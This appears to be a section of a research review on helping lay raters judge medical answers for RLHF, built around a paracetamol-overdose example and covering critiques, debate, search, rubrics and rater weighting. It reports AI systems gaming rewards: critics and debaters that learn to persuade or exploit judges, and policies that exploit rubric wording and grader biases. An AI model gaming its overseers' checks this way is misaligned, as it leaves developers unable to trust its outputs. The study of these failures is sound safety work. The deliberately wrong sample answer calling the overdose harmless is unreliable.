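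Access to the model also made people overconfident. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose to 75%. In one published case, a participant tried to work out which leadership style had produced the most work in a 1939 experiment. Using a strategy other participants recommended, the participant put options to the model as separate true-or-false questions and cleared the conversation between them. The model's replies contradicted each other about which style had produced the least work, but both counted against authoritarian leadership, the correct answer, and the participant chose democratic leadership.

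Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that people were less likely to get an exam question right if they exchanged more than one message with the model. They suspect that some of the gain came from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer on the rest. This works as long as people know things that the model doesn't, but a rater who knows no toxicology would defer on toxicology questions to the model she is supposed to supervise.

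Recchia and colleagues chose questions that participants would know little about. Each of 192 people answered four two-option questions, one each on medicine, contract law, evidence law and the constructed language Lojban. They knew that the model, from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 generation, was usually right. Its own answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

People were right 55% of the time before they chatted with the model and 71% of the time afterwards, significantly less than the model's 75%. The model's answer was wrong 192 times, and people were right in only 72 of those cases. In 20 of those 72, the model had switched to the correct answer during the chat. In 40 others, people had caught it in a contradiction, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. So some lay people can question a model skilfully, but participants missed most of its mistakes.

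### Written critiques

A critique is a short text, usually written by a model, that points out specific flaws in an answer. The rater then has to check a claimed mistake rather than find one. This could help a great deal, because finding mistakes is hard even for trained people. In Cecil and Freedman's study, an individual annotator caught only about a fifth of the errors in medical answers.

Early results are promising but limited. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) reports that raters noted more flaws and rated answers lower when they could see a model's critiques. The biggest increase was in minor flaws, but raters also noted more major and critical ones. The critiques hardly changed how long they took. Raters edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted, which could mean that the critiques were good or that the raters didn't check them carefully.

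McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticize code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and the models caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called flawless, mostly in tasks other than coding. But they sometimes invented bugs, which could lead a rater to reject correct code. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer.

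Neither result shows how often a critique leads a lay rater to prefer the right medical answer. Critiques of code are also unusually easy to check, since a programmer who doubts a claimed bug can run the program.

### A critique of the paracetamol answer

For the overdose pair, a useful critique of answer B, the one that says the dose was harmless, might read:

> This answer assumes the dose was harmless because the user has no symptoms. Liver damage from paracetamol peaks three to four days after the dose, and patients can feel well before then. Under the NHS Greater Glasgow & Clyde guideline, staff should refer every reported overdose to hospital for blood tests, even without significant early symptoms. This user is already twelve hours past the dose and should go to hospital now.

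The critique has to identify the faulty inference, because a rater who shares the misconception will not notice it. It also has to include the missing fact, a source where the rater can find it, and what it means for this user. A warning such as "This may be medically inaccurate" would do none of this, and the rater could apply it equally to answer A.

She can check much of it in a few minutes. She can open the guideline, see that a health service published it, and find the passages on referral and delayed liver damage. She can also see that the user has reported an overdose, so the rule applies. That is enough for her to rank A first, even if she still finds it odd that a poisoned person can feel fine.

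She has to take the medical claims on trust, including the guideline's account of when the liver fails. She also has to assume that a guideline written for Scottish mental health services applies to a stranger on the internet, that no exception elsewhere in the document covers his case, and that the critique identifies the most important flaw.

That last assumption can fail even when every quotation is genuine, because checking quotations can expose invented evidence but not evidence selected to mislead. A misleading critique of answer A could point out that, after a smaller dose, doctors wait for the blood result before giving the antidote, as BMJ Best Practice advises. It could add that most patients in a published review of paracetamol overdoses had normal liver tests and all of them went home well. Both statements are accurate, and a rater who looked them up might conclude that A was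 alarmist. But the user can't get a blood result without going for a test, and the patients in the review had gone to hospital.

### Debate

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers, each sees what the other has written, and a judge picks the winner. Each model therefore has a reason to point out flaws in the other's case. The hope is that a false case is easier to expose than to defend. For example, if the model defending answer B cites patients who recovered, the model defending answer A can reply that those patients had been in a hospital.

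In the best-known early debate experiments, the debaters had a story that the judge could not read. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Michael and colleagues (2023) found that judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser, and Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges. The paper adds that a later comparison without a hidden text found no consistent advantage for debate over having judges simply answer the question. The overdose question falls between these settings, because the rater can open the guideline but lacks the background to interpret it.

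Two recent trials used topics closer to medicine and science. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether claims about the disease were true. Two copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources debated each claim, and the judge could question them over three rounds. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single copy argued for an assigned answer that was right about half the time.

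Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They balanced each group so that about half the judges began with a false general belief about the subject. Each judge read one debate and chose between two statements.

| Judges' accuracy | Before → after a debate | Before → after a single adviser |
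|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, all judges (Rahman and colleagues) | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Judges with mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical judges | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Science and technology (Carro and colleagues) | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

Debate helped in both trials, and it helped the COVID-19 sceptics as much as everyone else. The size of the gain could matter a lot in training. In the earlier two-answer example with β = 0.2, a model that starts at 70% correct ends at about 29% if 41.3% of raters choose the right answer, and at about 92% if 57.6% do. I would not rely on the 92% figure, because the percentages imply that Carro and colleagues had only about 92 judges in this condition, so a final accuracy of 57.6% is still compatible with guessing. As with the surveys of lay readers, most judges could also have been wrong on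 some questions, which the average would not show.

In Rahman and colleagues' trial, judges who began with the right answer gave it up about half the time when a single adviser argued for the wrong one. Among judges with mainstream views, the figure was about 60%. Debate misled judges less often. Those with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with an adviser.

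This comparison makes debate look better than it should, because a good model would get a common drug question wrong much less than half the time. Ranking also differs from consultancy because the rater already sees two answers. Recchia and colleagues tested something close to that by showing half of their participants the model's arguments for both options before the chat. Those participants ended at 73% accuracy and the others at 69%, with no significant difference in how much the two groups improved. The participants who saw both arguments did better on the questions that the model got wrong, but this finding was exploratory. Neither debate trial compared a debate with two full answers side by side, so it isn't clear how much the exchange of replies would add to an ordinary ranking.

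Combining several judges' verdicts may improve accuracy further. When Carro and colleagues combined individual verdicts into votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting the judges discuss the debate with one another made no difference. Verdicts given with at least 75% confidence were right 74% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all verdicts, so a developer could send the less confident ones to a specialist.

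Replacing the lay judge with a weaker model is less promising. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

### References and search

The most obvious way to help raters is to let them look things up. Non-experts did poorly on the *GPQA* test even with web access, but its questions were designed to be hard to answer by searching. In a fairer test, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 lay freelancers to answer 48 two-option questions each, on surgery, law and Lojban, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone first saw GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, and the answer was right 75% of the time. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer.

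The freelancers' accuracy was 74% without the list of suggested questions and 73% with it. Ten other people who had only the web and no AI answer also averaged 73%. Seeing the model's answer therefore did not improve the freelancers' accuracy overall, and hours of research did not make them more accurate than the model. Specialists thought only about 40% of the suggested questions would lead a non-specialist in a useful direction, which may be why the list did not help.

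More worryingly, doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This happened even in the second group of participants, who were offered a $15 bonus for each correct answer. A wrong answer usually contains several true statements, and each one that a reader confirms can seem to support the conclusion. A reader checking answer B, for example, might confirm that many people who take too much paracetamol recover, and stop there.

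Two of the ten people without an AI answer scored 90% and 88%, better than all 106 freelancers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. With so few people, the spread could be partly luck, but it suggests a developer could gain a good deal by testing raters for research skill.

#### What to show the rater

Search may work better if a model finds the evidence and the rater judges the answer. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* with crowdworkers who judged whether single sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. The researchers' fact-checking model was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual crowdworkers and 80.6% for their majority vote.

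On the 280 of 1,918 sentences where the model's confidence was lowest, the crowdworkers' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time, compared with only 60.5% for the model's. Using the crowd's verdicts for those sentences and the model's for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%. This rose to 91.3% when the crowdworkers could also see search results and quoted evidence for the difficult sentences. Showing them the model's verdict, explanation and confidence led them to rely on the model too much.

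As the crowdworkers gained practice, the evidence stopped helping and the aids that showed the model's judgment became harmful, so a developer would need to keep testing an aid after introducing it. The sentences also came from all kinds of conversations, and the correct labels came from careful raters rather than specialists. A crowdworker may find it easier to check a date against a web page than to apply a guideline to a patient.

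*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, tested explanations that extract relevant passages and show how they bear on the verdict. People who saw these explanations did not rely on wrong advice more than people who saw no explanation. In earlier studies, summaries that only argued for a verdict had misled people. The paper also warns that cherry-picked evidence could be very persuasive, which is the problem with the misleading critique of answer A.

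Raters can learn very little about an answer's quality from whether it has references. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) scored the AI summaries in Google's search results against physicians' criteria for medical questions. Summaries with sources scored 39.2% for accuracy and completeness, and those without scored 40.4%. Scores were also unrelated to how well the cited sources supported a summary's statements. Most of the accuracy points lost were for missing content rather than false statements, and checking each sentence against its source would not reveal what was missing.

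Specialists also need some protection against misplaced reliance on a model. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians who assess skin conditions in their work used a model without knowing that its answers or citations would be wrong on some questions. The model made them more accurate overall, but they also relied on it when they shouldn't have.

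### Whether an aid learns to persuade

A critic trained on raters' approval has the same incentive as the policy, because it gains reward when raters find a critique convincing, whether or not the critique is right. McAleese and colleagues trained their critics with RLHF, and the 2022 critique model learned from the same pool of raters that it later assisted. Such critics could become more convincing without becoming more accurate, as the policies did in Wen and colleagues' experiment. For example, lay raters who believe that a poison acts quickly might approve of a critique that calls answer A alarmist, and the critic would learn to write similar critiques.

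One reply is that a critique is easier to check than the answer it criticizes, because it makes one specific claim and can point to a source. This is true of the honest paracetamol critique, but only partly true of the misleading one. A second reply is that, in a debate, a model that misleads the judge gives its opponent something to expose, so training both sides to win does not necessarily favour the false side.

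There is some evidence for the second reply. According to Carro and colleagues, making debaters more persuasive raised judges' accuracy in the hidden-text experiments, and a 2024 experiment that trained models to win debates against copies of themselves had a similar result. Recchia and colleagues note that the opposite happened with a single adviser in Khan and colleagues' experiments, where stronger advisers led to less accurate judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) extends the case for debate to the labels used in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trains the models themselves through debates in which one model proposes a solution, another criticizes it, the first replies, and a judge decides. Carro and colleagues call this the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary training on an AI model's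 feedback.

But competition doesn't remove the problem. Carro and colleagues also describe a 2026 experiment in which debate training with a weaker model as judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters still learned to exploit the judge. They cite theoretical work showing that a judge's systematic errors can let a dishonest debater win. A shared misconception about poisons is one such error. A more varied group of judges might help if some of them don't hold the misconception.

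The trials with human judges can't settle this, because they used the released versions of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, which weren't trained to win over those judges. A direct test would be to train a critic on lay raters' approval of its critiques of answers about drugs, then have toxicologists check whether raters who read the critiques choose the right answer more often. The developer could also reward the critic only when its critique moves a rater towards an answer that toxicologists have already confirmed. That would remove much of the incentive to mislead, at least on questions like those in training, but it requires specialists to judge a sample of the answers.

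## Trials of changing the raters or the reward

A developer who needs toxicologists to check some answers could ask them to do the ranking too. The developer could also have a language model do the ranking, give reliable raters more weight, or replace overall rankings with scores for each answer against a list of criteria. Researchers have tried all four, but have rarely included lay raters for comparison.

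### Specialists as raters

PharmaGPT, a family of models for drug research and chemistry from the company PatSnap, is an early attempt in pharmacology. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *PharmaGPT* that expert annotators ranked several answers to each of 50,000 instructions, with answers drawn from PharmaGPT models of various sizes, GPT-4 and ChatGPT-3.5. The team trained a 70-billion-parameter reward model on these rankings. During reinforcement learning, the policy generated four answers to each prompt and was trained on the one the reward model scored highest.

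The published tests don't show how much the expert rankings helped, if at all. Version 0.1 scored between 2.5 and 5 on the three sections of NAPLEX, the licensing exam for North American pharmacists, and version 0.7 scored 66, 68 and 76. But the paper attributes this rise to larger models in one place and to repeated fine-tuning in another, and it doesn't compare any model before and after RLHF. No lay raters took part. The paper also lists NAPLEX among its specialized data sources, so the models may have trained on similar questions.

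Chen, Wang and colleagues don't say what the rankings cost, but the value of specialist and lay rankings can be roughly compared from their implied accuracies on medication questions, 73% for specialists and 61% for lay people. If errors are random and independent, the number of rankings needed for a given level of certainty is proportional to p(1 − p)/(p − 0.5)², where p is the accuracy. By this formula, one specialist ranking is worth about five lay rankings of the same pair, so lay rankings would be better value if specialists charged ten times as much. This estimate doesn't hold if most lay raters share a misconception.

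Sending specialists only the questions in their field would save money. The developer would have to choose those questions by topic, not by how much lay raters disagree.

### Models as raters

Labelling with language models is much cheaper, and cost $120 for *Hippocrates*. It is harder to tell how often a model's judgment matches a specialist's.

In *Are Expert-Level Language Models Expert-Level Annotators?* (2024), Tseng, Chen and colleagues gave four models the written guidelines that experts had followed when labelling six datasets in finance, biomedicine and law. GPT-4o did best, matching the experts' labels on 67.8% of items on average. Taking the majority label from five attempts raised this to 69.6% but tripled the cost. A follow-up on five datasets, *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), found a best average of 68.9% for models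 without extended reasoning. The reasoning models o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were rarely significantly better. Accuracy improved when three models discussed their labels, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its label, even when it was wrong.

The 2024 paper overstates the gap when it describes GPT-4o as about 32% behind human experts, because the experts' labels define the right answer and so the experts score 100% automatically. Many of the tasks also depend on a labelling scheme as much as on knowledge. One task is to classify part of a research abstract as background, purpose, method or findings. A model could fail at this and still state correctly that paracetamol damages the liver after a delay. Neither study tested preference rankings or included lay raters.

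Newer models have done fairly well when given a specific point to check. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), GPT-5.1 judged whether answers to Chinese medical questions met rubric criteria, with a macro-F1 of 0.78 against one group of physicians and 0.74 against another. *MedRealMM* (2026) reports similar checks of 1,797 criteria. GPT-5's agreement with physicians, measured by AC1 (another statistic that allows for chance), was 0.92 for criteria about undesirable content and 0.77 for criteria about desirable content. Physicians were more willing than GPT-5 to give credit for desirable content.

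In *ProMedical*, Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested models on pairs of medical answers that licensed physicians had judged. GPT-5 chose the same answer as the physicians in 92% of comparisons about accuracy and completeness, but only 77% of those about safety. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 91% and 66%. There were only 230 safety comparisons, but the difference is large, and these comparisons matter most for an overdose.

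Models seem to do worse when they judge an answer as a whole than when they grade it by separate criteria. In a small comparison with two physicians, *LiveMedBench* (2026) found that a model's overall scores correlated with the physicians' scores at 0.26 at most, and that grading by separate criteria matched them better.

A developer who uses one model for all the rankings gets that model's misconceptions in all of them. Adding a second model helps only if it makes different mistakes, and agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that rewording rubrics for clarity, without using human labels, made model judges agree more with each other but not with people.

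### Weighting raters by reliability

If a developer keeps its human raters, it can try to work out which of them to trust. One way is to add a trust value α to the Bradley-Terry formula for each rater:

P(rater k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αₖ(rA − rB)))

Suppose A's true lead is 2.2 points. A rater with α = 1 chooses A 90% of the time, one with α = 0.5 chooses it 75% of the time, and one with α = 0 guesses. A rater with α = −1 chooses A 10% of the time, so her rankings are informative if the developer reverses them.

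An older formula gives each rater a fixed probability q of reporting the choice that the ordinary formula predicts, and a probability 1 − q of reporting the opposite. If A leads by ten points, a rater with α = 0.5 almost never errs, but one with q = 0.7 still errs 30% of the time. The older formula probably better describes a lay rater who can't tell a lifesaving answer from a deadly one.

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, use the first formula in a method that learns the rewards and the trust values together. It starts by trusting every rater equally and giving every option the same reward, so the first update is an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, in which the majority determines which options get higher rewards. It then raises its trust in raters who tend to agree with the learned rewards and lowers it towards zero for raters whose choices are unrelated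 to those rewards. If a rater consistently contradicts the rewards, her trust value becomes negative and the method inverts her choices.

The method needs only a code that identifies each rater, and no two raters have to judge the same pair. A developer that already records who ranked what can therefore use it at almost no extra cost. In simulations with three reliable raters and one who systematically preferred the worse option, it learned the right direction of preference in all 200 runs. It also improved the training of simulated robots when one rater in four was unreliable. Hosseini and colleagues did not test it with people or language models.

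Several methods do something similar for language models. As Hosseini and colleagues describe them, Robust DPO assumes that some labels have flipped at random and corrects the loss for it, while RE-PO estimates how reliable each rater is and how likely each label is to be correct, then reweights the updates accordingly. If ε is the share of flipped labels, a standard correction replaces the loss for a pair on which the rater chose A with

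[(1 − ε) × loss(A over B) − ε × loss(B over A)] / (1 − 2ε)

On average, this equals the loss on the labels before any were flipped. The correction turns an observed share s into (s − ε)/(1 − 2ε). In the earlier example, where 40% of raters know about paracetamol and 60% guess, guessing has the same effect as flipping 30% of informed labels. The correction then turns A's 66% back into 90%, which is how often informed raters choose it.

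#### When most raters share the error

If the uninformed 60% all choose B, A's share is 36%, and the same correction lowers it to 15%. With β = 0.2, a model that starts at 70% correct ends at about 0.04%, compared with 12% without the correction. The correction treats the informed raters' choices as noise and removes most of them.

Trust values don't solve this either, because reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves the formula's predictions unchanged. If six raters disagree with four about toxicology, the rankings fit equally well whether the six or the four share a misconception. Hosseini and colleagues' method learns the preferences of the six. When they simulated one reliable rater and three who preferred the worse option, it learned the wrong direction in all 200 runs. Across every possible mixture of ten raters, it was right about 99% of the time when reliable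 raters outnumbered those with reversed preferences, and failed when the reliable raters were outnumbered. Raters who guessed made little difference.

In a dataset containing only questions like the overdose one, the method could therefore invert the toxicologists' choices. If it did so fully, A's share would fall from 36% to 4%. In a dataset mostly about emails and recipes, the method would probably give lay raters and toxicologists similar trust values, because they agree on most of those questions. The same values would apply to the overdose question, so B would still win there, as it did without the weighting.

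A rater's reliability could instead depend on the topic. Hosseini and colleagues mention a method by Czempin and colleagues that allows this, but it uses a set of trusted labels to choose the final model. Trusted labels seem hard to avoid. A developer could, for example, have toxicologists write 60 test pairs and keep the raters who get at least two thirds right. If raters' true accuracies were 73% and 61%, the test would still wrongly keep or reject roughly one in six. It would also need counterintuitive facts, since a rater can do well on ordinary drug questions and still believe that feeling well means being safe.

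Agreement between raters can also mislead when a developer uses it to measure how strong a preference is. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to simulate ten judgements of each pair, then trained a reward model to put a larger margin between the two scores when the ten agreed. The reward model's correlation with people's estimates of public opinion rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on questions with several good answers and stayed at 0.80 on questions with one. This is a sensible way to handle differences in taste, but on the overdose pair, ten judgements based on the same misconception would give B the largest possible margin.

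### Written criteria

Specialists can write a rubric that lists what a good answer to a question should contain, instead of judging each answer themselves. Someone else can then check each answer against it.

HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark, is the best-known medical example. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. Each criterion carries points, which are negative for undesirable content. As *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, an answer's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total positive points.

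A short rubric for the paracetamol question might look like this. The points are illustrative, and a toxicologist would need to set them.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to get urgent medical care | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Explains that feeling well does not rule out liver injury | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Says that the user needs a blood test | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Asks how much the user took and over what period | 3 | 0 | 0 |
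| Asks whether the overdose was deliberate and whether the user is safe now | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses plain language | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| States or implies that the dose was harmless | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| **Score** | 28 available | 22/28 = 79% | −8/28 = −29% |

A lay rater could fill in the last two columns without knowing any toxicology, because she only has to check what each answer contains. If a developer used these scores as the reward, with β = 0.2, a model that started at 70% correct would end at about 99.8%. The rubric would also reward any new answer that asked about the dose. A ranking of A above B can't teach a model to ask, because neither answer does.

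Rubrics can also be cheaper than rankings in the long run, because developers can use the same rubric to score every answer to a question, whereas they have to collect new rankings of a policy's answers each time the policy changes.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analyses 60,896 physician verdicts on whether an answer meets a criterion and finds disagreement in 22.5% of cases. It also cites HealthBench's own agreement figures, which range from 55% to 75% both between physicians and between physicians and a model, so a model grader is about as consistent with a physician as another physician is. These figures are probably macro-F1 scores, not simple percentages of agreement, so they can't be compared directly with the 22.5%. Some of the physicians' disagreement comes from different views of what makes a good answer, so clearer wording won't remove all of it.

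#### Training on rubrics

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes how to train a model this way without asking specialists to write thousands of rubrics. The researchers gave o3-mini and GPT-4o a reference answer to each medical or scientific question and had them write 7 to 20 criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall. They then trained smaller models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several answers to each question and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. The specialist knowledge comes from the reference answer, so any errors or omissions in it will probably carry over into the rubric.

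Geng and colleagues involve physicians more directly. Gemini 3 Pro drafted the rubrics, and medical professionals corrected them in batches of 500, with each corrected batch serving as examples for the next. Eventually, 96.4% of the drafts passed the experts' review. GPT-4.1 decided which criteria each answer met and matched the experts' decisions 93.2% of the time. This produced about 50,000 training examples, which the experts could not have written by hand at a reasonable cost, though the paper gives no total cost.

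*ProMedical* also treats safety differently from HealthBench, where an answer can make up for a dangerous statement by earning enough points elsewhere. For training a policy, Geng and colleagues calculate

reward = (main score + a × bonus points, kept between 0 and 1 + b) − λ × safety violations

The main score is at most 1, and λ is at least 1 + b, so a single violation cancels all the points an answer can get. Answer B could not score above zero, however well it was written. But a single false alarm does the same to a correct answer. On the test set, about one in twelve of the reward model's safety alarms was false, and the model missed about one in eight violations.

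The 8-billion-parameter reward model chose the same answer as the physicians 86.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for GPT-5 and 64.3% for the model it was built from. The test rubrics came from the same process as the training rubrics, which gives the reward model an advantage over GPT-5.

Geng and colleagues claim in their paper's summary that training a policy against this reward model improved overall accuracy by 22.3% and safety by 21.7%. These figures almost exactly match the difference between the reward model and its starting model when both act as judges, so they seem to reflect better ranking of answers rather than better answers. Geng and colleagues do report separately that the trained policy beat policies trained on other rewards, both on HealthBench and on their own test.

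Another of their experiments tested the effect of the labels alone. They kept the questions and answers of an existing medical preference dataset, relabelled the pairs with different kinds of rubrics, and trained the same model on each version. The model scored 80.5% with the original labels, 79.0% with rubrics in the style of *Rubrics as Rewards* and 81.9% with their own rubrics. The best variant, which used retrieved medical texts and trained on each criterion separately, reached 84.3%. The gains are modest, and none of the versions used lay rankings, so the experiment can't show how much rubrics would improve on them.

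#### What a rubric leaves out

A rubric can only penalise mistakes its writer thought of. For example, an answer C might repeat answer A, ask how much the user took, and add that the antidote stops working after eight hours, so there is no point in waiting long at the hospital. The addition is false and could persuade the user to go home. But no criterion covers it, so C scores 25/28 (89%) and beats A, although a toxicologist would rank A first.

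Most rubric criteria reward an answer for including something, which favours answers that include a lot. In the medical rubrics that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* used for training, 90.2% of the criteria checked that something was present and only 8.6% that something was absent. In HealthBench, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%. The study found the same patterns, but weaker, when it scored its trained models on HealthBench, which would fit with HealthBench's better balance. *RubricArmor* (2026) summarises other evidence that policies learn to satisfy the literal wording of a rubric while the overall quality of their answers falls, and that they exploit the grading model's biases.

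Graders also sometimes give credit for information an answer doesn't contain, which *MetaRubric* (2026) calls vacuous credit. In its tests, model judges sometimes kept awarding a criterion after the researchers had removed the required information from the answer. One such mistake can reverse the direction of training. Suppose four answers to the paracetamol question average 60%, and one of them scores 68% only because the grader credited it for a blood test it never mentions. Without the 4 rubric points for that test, its score drops to 54% and the average to 56%. GRPO should have made this answer less likely because its correct score is below average, but made it more likely. Adding explicit checks that the information was present, along with adapting the rubrics, improved results on medical tasks.

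*Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks for gaming during training by having a second, stronger model grade the same answers every 20 steps. If the training judge's scores keep rising and the stronger judge's don't, the policy is probably gaming the training judge. To prevent this, the method leaves out a random part of the rubric at each step, so that the policy can't tailor its answers to one fixed list. *RubricArmor* instead tries to repair faulty rubrics before training starts. Repairing the rubric is more relevant to answer C, because leaving out criteria can't add the missing one about the antidote. A stronger judge might not detect the problem with C either, unless it has learned that the antidote can still help after eight hours.

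### Automatic checks

For some questions, a program can check the answer. If a 60 kg adult took twenty 500 mg tablets within an hour, the dose was 167 mg per kilogram, above the threshold of 150 mg per kilogram in BMJ Best Practice's advice on the antidote. A program can compare a model's calculation with the correct number thousands of times at almost no cost, and a confident tone doesn't affect the result. But it can't check whether the model should have asked about the dose. Models can also game a narrow check, as happened when Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for writing programs that passed two easy tests.

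Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, automate part of a harder judgement, whether a model should answer at all. They started with 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each with a passage that supports the answer. They gave four models this passage among nine irrelevant ones in half of the cases, and only irrelevant passages in the other half. The researchers therefore knew, without asking a lawyer, when the passages were insufficient and could prefer an answer that stated this.

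When the passage was available, another language model labelled the answers. An answer that attempted the question was preferred to one that did not, and ties were broken by support from the documents, then correctness, then completeness. This produced 1,220 pairs for training and testing. Pairs rebuilt from other models' labels had the same preferred answer 91.7% of the time and the opposite one 1.2% of the time, but lawyers did not check the pairs.

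Before training, an 8-billion-parameter model chose the preferred answer in 59.3% of the test pairs. Training on the legal pairs with DPO raised this only to 61.9%. Admissions of ignorance are usually much shorter than answers, so the model could learn to judge length instead of evidence. When the researchers rewrote the answers to be similar in length, accuracy rose to 81.8%, and adding general, non-legal pairs brought it to 84.9%. Franzone and colleagues tested only the models' ability to choose between answers and did not test whether they would write better ones.

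The approach could work for drug questions if a developer supplied treatment guidelines instead of legal texts. Given the right guideline, a reward model would have evidence for preferring answer A, since the guideline contradicts B. But the rule for missing evidence ranks any admission of ignorance above any attempt to answer, even a correct one. If the search failed to find the paracetamol guideline, "the documents don't cover this" would score higher than "go to hospital now". Toxicologists would have to write an exception for emergencies.
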